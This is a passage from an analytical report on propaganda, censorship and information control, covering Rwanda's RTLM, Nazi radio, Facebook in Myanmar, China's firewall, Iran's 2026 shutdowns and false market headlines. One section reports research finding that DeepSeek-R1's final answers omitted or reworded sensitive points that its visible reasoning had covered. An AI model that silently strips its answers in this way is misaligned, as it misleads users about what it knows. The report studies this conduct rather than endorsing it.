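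Critics of the Romanian court can argue that its decision hurt the country more than the TikTok campaign did. No one knows how many votes the campaign changed, but the court discarded more than nine million, relying on intelligence that voters could not check. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that classified intelligence alone is not enough to justify annulling an election. After Simion lost the rerun, he alleged foreign interference and asked the court to annul that vote too, but the court refused.

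There was also a financial cost, though its size is hard to establish. The credit rating agency Fitch lowered the outlook for Romania's debt to negative in December 2024, citing political uncertainty but also a large budget deficit unrelated to TikTok.

Defenders of the annulment argue that hidden money could otherwise have helped put a president in office for five years, with influence over the army and foreign policy, and that a court could not easily have reversed the result later. Romania instead held a second election, in which turnout rose and the winner took office. The higher turnout suggests that voters did not generally lose faith in voting, although anger can also bring people to the polls.

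The Constitutional Court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, argues that the annulment was not an isolated case in Europe, according to ACTMedia's *Constitutional Court's head* (2026). Austria's highest court, for example, ordered a new presidential run-off in 2016. But Austrian officials had broken the rules for counting postal votes, which is much easier to prove than the effect of videos on voters.

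In the United States in 2016, lost trust probably did more harm than changed votes, because the measured effect on voting was so small. For Romania, neither side can show which harm was greater. An operator who wanted to discredit Romanian democracy could have gained from either a Georgescu victory or an annulment that his supporters regarded as theft.

Courts elsewhere will face the same difficulty. If they demand proof that a campaign changed enough votes to alter the result, they will almost never be able to annul an election, because such proof hardly ever exists. If they require only visible manipulation, anyone who expects a rival to win could buy thousands of fake comments supporting the rival and then ask a court to annul the vote.

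## Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Myanmar

Nobody could tell how many Romanians the TikTok campaign had won over, partly because there was no similar group of voters it could not have reached. Rwanda did have a comparison group during the genocide of 1994. A radio station called for the killing of the country's Tutsi minority, but hills blocked its signal in some villages and not in similar ones nearby. Researchers call this a natural experiment because something close to chance determined who could hear the broadcasts.

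About a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi, and most of the rest were Hutu. Tutsi-led rebels invaded from Uganda in 1990 and signed a peace agreement with the government in August 1993. In April 1994 someone shot down the Hutu president's plane. Hutu extremists took over the government within days, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsis and many moderate Hutus.

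The station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), began broadcasting in July 1993 and quickly became the most popular in the country. Its founders belonged to the same movement as the militias. Presenters called Tutsis cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence. They also made it clear that the new government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in would be treated as accomplices of the enemy. Soldiers and militias did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Unlike a chatbot arguing about taxes, the broadcasts therefore informed listeners about which actions were safe and profitable.

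### How hills made the effect measurable

Comparing all the villages that could hear RTLM with all those that could not would be misleading. The main transmitter stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, where the extremists had their political base and relatively few Tutsis lived, so violence in the villages around it would have differed from violence elsewhere even without the station.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, dealt with this problem in four steps:

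1. He used radio engineers' software to predict which 90-metre squares of the country had a usable signal, given the shape of the land and the position and power of RTLM's two transmitters. This told him how much of each village had reception.
2. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district of about ten villages.
3. He adjusted for each village's altitude, how hilly it was and how far it was from a transmitter. The differences in reception that remained came mainly from whether a hill happened to stand in the way.
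4. He checked whether villages with better reception had more people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide.

Suppose two villages in the same commune are equally high and equally far from the transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. If 100 people took part in the killing in the village without reception, his estimates imply that between 162 and 169 would have taken part in the other if everybody there could receive RTLM. The national effect is much smaller because most of the country had partial or no reception. He attributes about 10% of all participation to the station, or 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 people prosecuted.

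Several checks support the result. Villages with good and bad reception did not differ measurably in population or in distance from towns and roads. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme state station, had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the violence. Prosecutions are an imperfect count of participants, but a later household survey also found more deaths among the children of women in villages that had received RTLM. Those who died were mainly sons, which fits other evidence that the killers targeted men and boys.

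Much of the effect appeared in places without reception. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres could receive the station. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM brought about 6,000 people into militia violence through reception in their own village and another 16,000 through these spillovers. Together, these two groups make up 29% of the people prosecuted for militia violence. The station accounts for only 6.5% of violence by individuals outside organised groups, and he found no spillover for this kind of violence. Militia members may have passed on what they had heard or recruited people in the next village, but he can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

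He also estimates that the station caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, but this figure is much less reliable because it assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative.

### Radio or recruiters

*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, by the political scientist Scott Straus, disputes the popular image of a "radio machete" that turned ordinary listeners into killers. Before the 2014 study, Straus argued that the station did not reach large parts of the country where genocide took place. A technician told the international tribunal for Rwanda that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used data from the Rwandan broadcasting agency that listed the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, the map of reception is wrong in many places. Random errors in such a map usually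 make an effect look smaller than it is, so they would be unlikely to produce a false effect, but they would make the national total unreliable.

The timing of the broadcasts also fits poorly with the popular image. Most of the killing happened before 8 May, but most of the worst broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the 34 broadcasts with tribunal transcripts are known to come from the first month.

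Straus's best evidence is a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, sampled at random in 15 prisons in 2002. Of those who answered, 85% said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person, often by going from house to house. Prisoners have reasons to lie, but few blamed the radio even though it would have been a convenient excuse.

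The survey and the natural experiment conflict less than they seem to. A man recruited by a militia leader from the next village would truthfully tell an interviewer that radio was not the reason he took part, even if the leader had acted because of a broadcast. Yanagizawa-Drott's method counts his participation as a spillover effect of radio. Straus found that the minority who said radio had incited them committed more violence and were more likely to have led others, although they may already have been the most willing to kill. He concludes that the station had a "marginal but real" effect, which is a fair description of Yanagizawa-Drott's 10% estimate. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of his argument, keeps that conclusion.

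Comparing villages can't settle everything the two disagree about. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an early draft of the study, pointed out that a local effect does not refute Straus's claim that broadcasts matter only within a wider context of violence. The method also misses anything that affected all villages equally. If RTLM helped extremists in the capital coordinate, and they then sent orders everywhere, violence would have risen in villages with and without reception. On the other hand, if someone had shut RTLM down, the extremists might have found another way to spread their message, in which case the 10% is too high.

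A more basic criticism is that people who could receive RTLM did not necessarily listen to it. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes an article that questions the 10% estimate and calls for qualitative evidence about what people listened to. About a third of households owned a radio in the 1991 census, though neighbours could listen together. If very few villagers tuned in to RTLM, either each listener must have had a very large influence on others, or the hills must be correlated with some other cause of violence that the checks missed.

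### German radio changes hands

In Germany, the same radio network broadcast first against the Nazis and then for them. It carried little politics before 1929. The government then introduced pro-government news programmes and gave the Nazis and the Communists no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the radio five weeks before an election. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compares Nazi gains in districts with stronger and weaker signals.

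| Election | Whom radio favoured | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Much of Germany is too flat for the Rwandan method, so Adena and colleagues also had to use differences in distance from the transmitters. This means places with good reception may have differed from others in ways that affected the vote. The researchers adjusted for distance from large towns, among other things, and found that signal strength generally did not predict election results from the years before radio carried political news.

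The reversal in 1933 is more convincing evidence than these adjustments. A change in radio content explains it more simply than a hidden difference between districts, which would have had to hold the Nazis back in 1930 and help them in 1933. Such a difference is still possible, because the new government also arrested Communist leaders and Nazis attacked their opponents' meetings, which may have affected some districts more than others.

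Later in the 1930s, radio affected how people treated their Jewish neighbours. Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and Jews deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after Germans had denounced them. Where the radio signal was stronger by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation between cities, deportations were 21% higher and letters 22% higher. Radio had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which the Nazi Party itself organised.

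These averages combine opposite effects. In cities where mobs had massacred Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community then but no massacre, the same increase in signal strength reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who recognised the broadcasts as lies thought worse of the regime, and some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

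If people had learned from radio only that the authorities would tolerate persecution, radio should not have reduced denunciations anywhere. So at least part of its effect probably came from changing minds, in one direction or the other. The evidence that propaganda backfired depends heavily on medieval massacres, which are a doubtful measure of attitudes almost 600 years later. Votes for an antisemitic party in 1924 are a more natural measure, and they support the less surprising half of the finding, that propaganda worked better where more people already agreed with it.

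Adena and colleagues conclude that restrictions on extremist speech can protect a weak democracy, and the 1930 result supports them. But the government had made radio a political tool for whoever held office, and Hitler gained control of it when he became chancellor. Restricting extremist speech would have been safer if a new chancellor could not have taken over the stations so easily.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

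Myanmar went online very late and mostly through one company. Only about 1% of its people had phones around 2010, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*, but by 2018 Facebook was an important source of news. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) recounts that a United Nations fact-finding mission described Facebook as effectively the country's internet.

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of the country, and drove hundreds of thousands of them into Bangladesh. Officials and Buddhist nationalists had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. Quartz reported that the nationalist monk Ashin Wirathu and government and military accounts spread propaganda against them on Facebook. Anti-Rohingya posts included racist cartoons, falsified images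 and staged news reports. Rohingya activists said that Facebook was removing their posts, which would have taken away some of the few corrections other users might have seen.

In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Myanmar's army had secretly used Facebook for years to spread hatred and false news, according to a summary by Transcend Media Service. Some of the army's pages looked like ordinary entertainment or beauty pages. The state ran this influence operation against a minority in its own country, on a platform it did not own.

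The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar called for named senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) reported that the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's report that August described the role more cautiously, also without quantifying it, as "significant", and called Facebook a "useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate".

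Facebook banned some accounts in Myanmar on 27 August 2018, the day the mission's report came out, according to Silicon Republic. In November it published an assessment it had commissioned from the consultancy BSR, and accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the assessment recommended a formal human rights policy, which Facebook said it was "looking into". Facebook also said it would supply posts as evidence for future trials, according to Asia Times.

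In December 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in California. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the refugees focused on Facebook's own design, claiming that its feed algorithm had promoted hatred against them.

The claim about the algorithm is plausible, because Facebook ranked posts partly by the reactions it expected them to get, as X does, and frightening posts about a hated minority get many reactions. But a post can also spread widely because people forward it to friends or because the army's accounts keep sharing it. To separate these causes, a researcher would need Facebook's records of what it showed to whom and an estimate of what people would have seen in a chronological feed.

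### Why Myanmar has no figure like Rwanda's 10%

A researcher who wanted to repeat the Rwandan study in Myanmar would need villages that lacked Facebook more or less by chance. But phone companies build masts where they expect customers, so villages without a signal tend to be poorer, more remote, and different in many other ways that could affect violence. A researcher could also infer less from reception about what people saw on Facebook than about what they heard on the radio. Everyone listening to RTLM at a given moment heard the same words, while two neighbours in Myanmar could open Facebook and see completely different posts.

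The violence would be just as hard to count, because Myanmar has no record comparable to that of Rwanda's local courts, which prosecuted people village by village. Soldiers also did much of the killing, and they went where their commanders sent them, regardless of what nearby villagers had been reading. Facebook may have helped the army mainly by making people in the rest of the country approve of the campaign or keep quiet about it. Comparing villages would not reveal such an effect, even with good data. The lack of an estimate is therefore not evidence that the effect was small.

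### When propaganda led to violence

| Condition | Rwanda, 1994 | Germany, late 1930s | Myanmar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant medium | Radio, with RTLM the most popular station | No, both radio and the press mattered, but the Nazis controlled both | Facebook |
| Few competing sources | Newspapers many villagers could not read, and some foreign and rebel radio | No legal independent press | Little online outside Facebook for most users |
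| Existing hatred | Decades of ethnic conflict and a civil war | Strong in some cities, weak in others | Decades of discrimination |
| Armed organisations ready to act | Army and militias | Police and Nazi party | Army |

Armed organisations probably made the greatest difference. RTLM had a much larger effect on militia violence than on violence by individuals, and according to Straus, local authorities and groups of violent men did the recruiting. Giti, a commune under government control, had no genocidal violence. In the earlier calculation for chatbots, small changes of opinion across a million people added up to very little. That calculation does not account for cases like Rwanda, where persuading a few local leaders who had men and weapons may have been enough.

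Competing sources seem to have weakened RTLM's effect, though the evidence is less direct. In communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher, the effect was about half as large. Results for literacy were similar. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. They may also have been better at judging what they heard, even though Rwandan schools taught a version of history full of ethnic stereotypes.

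Rwandans could also receive the BBC, Voice of America and the rebels' own station, so RTLM did not have information dominance as this report defines it. In Myanmar, Facebook was the dominant medium, but the company was separate from the army that wanted the violence and could have deleted the army's pages at any time. In both countries, strong influence over a few months was enough to do lasting harm, because correcting false claims after a massacre does not help the victims.

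These conditions still can't be used to predict where propaganda will lead to mass killing. Researchers studied Rwanda and Myanmar because atrocities had happened there. Other countries may have had one dominant medium, old hatreds and a brutal army without a genocide. Only a comparison that included those countries could show how dangerous the combination is.

Outsiders had chances to intervene. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal, but the American government decided against it. Opponents of jamming cited Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech, and the Pentagon put the cost at about $4 million. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, that was less than $80 for each person the broadcasts drew into the genocide. Facebook could simply remove the Myanmar army's pages, but it waited until a year after the campaign against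 the Rohingya began.

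## China and Iran, state control of the network and its cost to trade

China's government blocks most of the big foreign platforms, and the Chinese companies that replaced them have to follow its orders. It has therefore avoided the dependence of Myanmar's army, which spread its propaganda on a platform whose American owner could have shut it out at any time. China has come closer to information dominance within its own borders than any other large country, and it has remained one of the world's biggest trading nations. Iran's rulers have much less control over what people read from day to day. Twice in 2026 they cut almost the whole country off from the global internet, which was ruinous for many businesses.

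### How China controls each stage

The Great Firewall, which the Ministry of Public Security has operated since 2003, works at the carriage stage by stopping data from chosen foreign sites before it reaches users in China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018; published in the American Economic Review in 2019), Chen and Yang report that in the mid-2010s the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, Facebook and YouTube, and nine of the top 20 news sites.

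Inside the country, the government makes companies do much of the censoring. News outlets censor themselves or obey orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, and social networks such as Weibo and WeChat filter posts by keyword and delete others later. This lets officials supervise a limited number of firms instead of more than 700 million users. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that the censors tolerate a good deal of criticism and concentrate on posts that could lead people to act together. If the crane had collapsed at a Chinese port, a complaint about lazy port officials might stay online, while a call to meet at the port gates would probably be deleted.

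The Chinese government also adds posts of its own. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimates that it fabricates about 448 million a year. The paper finds that most of these posts avoid arguments and change the subject by praising the country, the Party's revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime. Many journalists and activists had believed that the government paid up to two million people to argue its case online while posing as ordinary citizens. The national total is extrapolated from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office, so it is less certain than the finding about what the posts contain.

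China's rules for generative AI extend companies' duties to the answers their chatbots give. Under measures in force since 15 August 2023, firms that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that finds its chatbot producing illegal content must stop the output and correct the model.

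### What Chinese chatbots leave out

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked it to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all of them in Chinese. Some requests produced only the error message "Content Exists Risk". In other cases, the model's reasoning covered sensitive points, such as government accountability, that its final answer left out or reworded. These omissions are harder for a user to notice than an error message because the answer still reads fluently.

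The overall refusal rate is a poor measure of political censorship. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The models differed in which subjects they refused, and DeepSeek often refused questions about sensitive Chinese topics, such as freedom of speech in English and suffering under communist rule in Chinese.

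Both tests are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the newest Chinese models. But they show more direct control than Waight and colleagues found, where years of state media had made even foreign chatbots' answers in Chinese more favourable to the government.

### Free access that few students used

Chinese users could bypass the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), software that sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to a server abroad. At the time of Chen and Yang's research, some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. Chen and Yang wanted to know whether the other 97% would read uncensored news if it were free.

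In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside the 331 who already used tools to get around censorship. They gave two thirds of the rest, chosen at random, a fast VPN that was free for 18 months. They also encouraged two thirds of the students, also chosen at random, to read foreign news. For the first two months they sent newsletters about blocked websites. Over the next two they gave four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for a correct answer that students could easily find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

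Free access alone changed very little. Only 55% of the students given the VPN without encouragement activated it, while 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated theirs. Active VPN users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, YouTube and social networks, but fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters made no difference either, but the quizzes did. After the payments stopped, students with both access and encouragement still spent an average of 3.4 more minutes a week on the New York Times than students with access alone. That is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the paper's paying American subscribers averaged on its website. In the week the Panama Papers revealed the offshore wealth of politicians around the world, the encouraged students more than doubled their usual reading time. When the free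 VPN expired, 23% of them paid to renew it.

Their knowledge and opinions changed too. In the final survey, they correctly answered nearly one more of the seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had censored. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who had not read foreign news. They were no more likely to protest, but the share planning on graduate study abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among the other students. Across all the outcomes, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to about the 55th.

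Some of the foreign-news readers' new beliefs were less accurate than their old ones. The researchers paid students for good forecasts of the Shanghai stock index at the end of 2017. The foreign-news readers expected about 3,046 points and the other students about 3,363, and the index closed at 3,307. Students learned about events the government had hidden by reading uncensored news, but it also seems to have made them too pessimistic about Chinese shares.

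Knowledge spread slowly between students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang put this figure into a simple model and concluded that the censorship could survive even if far more students had free VPNs. If every student also got the encouragement, nearly all of them would become informed. The model assumes the government would not respond, which is unlikely. The participants were elite students, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the end, at similar rates in every group.

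Chinese censorship therefore depends heavily on people not looking for what it hides. Rival sources can get around the censorship, but most people don't think they're worth the effort. This resembles Libicki's picture of a country that drifts into an information system and would need "a determined act of will" to leave it.

Sudden and obvious blocks can lead people to visit more censored websites. Chen and Yang cite research on September 2014, when the Chinese government blocked Instagram overnight. Many of its users got VPNs to keep using it, and then visited other blocked websites for the first time.

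### Bad news that never reaches the ruler

Censorship can also hide problems from the government that orders it. Suppose provincial officials tell the platforms to delete every post about the crane accident to cover it up. The ministry in the capital depends on those same officials for its reports, so if they hide a grain shortage in the same way, it may not find out until the mills run out of grain. Fear makes this worse, because people who expect to be punished for complaining will praise a failing policy. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think.

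A government can ease the problem by leaving some complaints online. Chen and Yang cite two studies which argue that China's government deliberately permits limited sensitive material on social media to help it deal with discontent, and another which found that posts can help predict protests. This fits the pattern of deletions that King, Pan and Roberts found. If a government leaves up complaints about a port but deletes calls to gather at its gates, it can learn that something is wrong without facing a crowd.

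People may also be more candid than rulers fear, at least with some questioners. In Chen and Yang's opening survey, 68.9% of students who were asked directly did not completely trust the central government. The figure was 69.7% with a method that concealed each student's answer. But the researchers had promised anonymity and independence from the state, so students might have answered an official differently.

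Language models could summarise millions of complaints for a ministry that has no time to read them. But they couldn't summarise complaints that people were too afraid to write, or that provincial censors had already deleted to cover up local problems. A model trained mostly on censored text might also miss a problem that the text rarely mentions.

### Iran disconnects

Iran's state-run Telecommunication Infrastructure Company operates the main gateway between the country's networks and the rest of the world, so the government can cut nearly all of them off from a single point. It did this during mass protests on 8 January 2026. International traffic had fallen almost to zero by 10:15 that evening, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026), and access returned on 25 January. The government imposed a partial cut on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran,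 and a nearly complete one the next day that lasted until 26 May. The monitoring group NetBlocks counts 88 days from the start of the war and calls this shutdown the longest nationwide one on record.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured both shutdowns from outside the country. Scanners that search the whole internet for devices found about 935,000 in Iran at the start of January and 10,000 to 11,000, or about 1% of that number, in late March and early April. Most of the devices that stayed visible throughout were infrastructure, such as the core of a mobile network and the state's gateway, and some were on foreign networks that the gateway never controlled.

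Networks announce to one another which addresses they can deliver data to. Iran withdrew many of these announcements in its 2019 shutdown. In January 2026, TIC withdrew nearly all the announcements for addresses in the newer IPv6 format, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. But most announcements for addresses in the older IPv4 format stayed in place during both shutdowns, and TIC silently discarded the data at the border. A monitor that tracked only the IPv4 announcements would have detected almost nothing unusual.

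After access returned, the scanners showed about 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before, but this count was also misleading. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to equipment at the gateway that sends fake replies from addresses no device uses.

Iran could stay disconnected for so long because it had built a domestic network that works without outside connections. Banking and delivery services continued on it, according to The National's *Internet restored to tens of millions in Iran after three-month blackout* (2026). Some officials and other favoured users could still access the global internet with "white SIM cards".

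In April, state-backed telecoms companies in Iran began selling "Pro Internet" to businesses. Prinsloo, Solon and Newman report in *Iran restores limited internet connectivity in rare move to stem war losses* that firms had to verify their identity, explain why they needed a connection and supply documents. Iran's Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 commercial card holders would be invited to register. Data cost many times the usual price, and some Iranians refused on principle to use what they called a class-based internet. Starlink offered another way to get online, but users risked prison.

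### What happened to businesses

People who sold through Instagram, WhatsApp or Telegram lost most of their customers at once. The economist Hassan Mansur told DW that online businesses' revenue had fallen by an estimated 50% to 90%. The government said sellers had moved to Iranian apps such as Rubika, but people in the trade replied that the audiences there were far smaller, according to Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports that Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin. These claims come from interested parties on both sides, and none separates the effects of the shutdown from those of war, sanctions and a falling currency.

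Banks suffered less visibly because domestic payments could run on the domestic network, but they were not protected from a drop in sales. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* cites one source's claim that online payments halved within two weeks during the 2022 protests, when Iran also restricted access. Blocking VPNs and encrypted connections can also break companies' payment systems, log-in checks and email. Exporters also could not use Rubika to reach foreign buyers, who are not on it. Ynet reports that the shutdown severely damaged online businesses' ability to advertise and sell at home and abroad, but the published loss figures don't separate exporters from other businesses.

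### How to put a price on a shutdown

Most estimates start from a simple formula:

cost = daily output of the digital economy × days of shutdown

*The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by the digital rights group ASL19, estimates the cost of shutdowns from the digital economy's share of national output. The International Monetary Fund put Iran's annual output at $371.2 billion, or about $1.017 billion a day. Iranian officials say the digital economy makes up about 4% of this, or roughly $41 million a day. Over 88 days, that comes to $3.6 billion, just under 1% of a year's output.

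The formula assumes that the whole digital economy stops and the rest of the economy is unaffected. If half of the digital economy kept working on the domestic network, the loss would fall to about $20 million a day. If firms outside the digital economy lost as much as those inside it, the original $41 million would double. The formula also overstates the cost by counting postponed sales as lost, and understates it by leaving out businesses that never reopen.

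Published figures for Iran differ by a factor of about 20.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Loss per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications minister | "Core" of the digital economy | $3–4 million | ASL19 |
| Deputy minister | Not specified | Up to $4.3 million | The National |
| Communications minister | Digital economy and side effects | $32–38 million | ASL19 |
| NetBlocks | Modelled loss of national output | More than $37 million | The National |
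| ASL19's fact-checkers | 4% of national output | $41 million | ASL19 |
| Afshin Kolahi | Direct and indirect losses | $70–80 million | ASL19 |

Estimates of the shutdown's cost differ mostly because they define the cost differently. The National's *View from Tehran internet shutdown deepens economic pain as uncertainty drags on* (2026) contrasts the deputy minister's $4.3 million with NetBlocks' $37 million, but the deputy may have counted only the core of the digital economy. That same month, the minister gave figures of 500 billion tomans (the everyday unit of Iranian money) for the core and 5,000 billion for the whole digital economy, including side effects. The deputy's figure is close to the smaller one, so the gap may not mean that the government is hiding nearly 90% of the damage, as the comparison suggests.

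The larger figure is worth about $38 million at the official exchange rate and $32 million at the market rate. In the speech that ASL19 quotes, Kolahi put total direct and indirect losses at $70 million to $80 million, but both Prinsloo et al. and bne IntelliNews reported $80 million as the indirect losses alone.

Several of the figures near $37 million also have a common origin. Fox News reported an analyst's estimate of $1.56 million an hour, or $37.4 million a day, which was calculated with NetBlocks' own tool, so the figure's appearance in several outlets isn't independent confirmation. The minister's estimate may be independent, but his ministry hasn't explained how it arrived at the number.

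Egypt's shutdown in 2011 caused similar daily losses relative to output, but it lasted five days, compared with 88 in Iran. The government cut almost all internet access from 28 January, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated direct losses of at least $90 million. That was about $18 million a day, or 3% to 4% of Egypt's daily output. Egypt had no domestic network comparable to Iran's. The shutdown did not keep Mubarak in power, and he resigned nine days after access returned.

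### Could AI replace the full cut?

AI greatly reduces the labour needed to monitor what people write. If a human censor needs ten seconds to read a post, a million posts take almost 2,800 hours, or about 350 eight-hour shifts. A language model could sort them the same day, leaving a small team to check the doubtful cases. It could also recognise a coded reference to a protest that a keyword filter would miss. A government that can remove individual posts this quickly has less reason to cut off internet access for a whole country.

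But a censor can only sort what it can read. Even with access to their students' VPN records, Chen and Yang could not see what the students in their experiment looked up on Google or watched on YouTube, because the connections were encrypted. AI can help recognise VPN traffic by its pattern, but this does not reveal the contents. AI is therefore most useful for censorship to a government like China's, whose people mostly use domestic platforms that must hand over or delete posts on request. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all Chinese, whereas many Iranians still depend on Instagram and Telegram.

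Iran's experience suggests that AI has so far supplemented internet shutdowns without replacing them. Recorded Future, a security company, judges in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI-driven surveillance, introduced during and after the 2022 protests, probably helped the government crush the unrest in January 2026, but the government still cut off the internet that month. The company also concludes that AI sped up what Iran was already doing rather than giving it new abilities.

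In April, Pro Internet eased the pressure on some Iranian firms by granting access according to occupation, which a government can do without any AI. Officials now want to make the arrangement permanent. By October they were considering a system that would give researchers, journalists and entrepreneurs international access during future restrictions, according to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink*. The government would unblock YouTube and Telegram only if they accepted its conditions. Doug Madory of the network monitoring firm Kentik told Prinsloo and colleagues that this kind of access can meet businesses' needs "and still keep the population in the dark".

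Pro Internet would recover only part of the lost trade. A shop that has it can reach its foreign supplier, but its customers are still offline, as one Iranian who worked online complained to DW. China partly avoids this problem because its domestic platforms have huge audiences and the authorities leave many VPNs alone, presumably for the sake of businesses that rely on them. China took years to build those platforms, and its home market is many times the size of Iran's.

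More precise filtering would keep customers connected, but political news often matters to business too. The topics Chen and Yang used in their quizzes included labour unrest, polluted groundwater and censored economic indicators, all of which an investor or importer would want to know about. If dockers at the grain port went on strike and a filter removed every mention of the strike but nothing else, the flour mill's buyer could still email the port's sales office, pay the invoice and track the ship. But he wouldn't learn about the strike until the grain failed to arrive, and next season he might buy from a country where the press can report strikes.

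## False headlines in the stock, oil and export markets

A false headline can move prices around the world within a minute, even if somebody corrects it within the hour. Censoring news of a dock strike hurts trade more slowly, as buyers discover the problem one by one. Reporters have reconstructed three price moves caused by false headlines, in 2013, 2025 and 2026, almost minute by minute.

### The hacked Associated Press account

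At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had broken into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The main American share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, KQED reported. Reuters estimated that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, lost $136.5 billion. AP announced the hack from another account within minutes, a White House spokesman said the president was fine, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, claimed responsibility, according to Daily Maverick (2013).

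The false tweet never appeared on AP's news wire, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes, so anyone who checked the wire would have had reason to doubt it. But many of the sellers were computer programs that read news and tweets and trade in fractions of a second, according to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

### A tariff pause that nobody had announced

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on goods from most of the world, and share prices fell for days. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide. Less than two hours later, traders were reading false headlines that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

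*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reconstructs how the claim spread. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* adds times and market figures from the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb | Czopek |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts the claim | Czopek |
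| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no tie to Bloomberg News, repeats it | Czopek |
| 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear | Czopek |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads the claim on air and says the channel will try to find its source | Wealth Professional |
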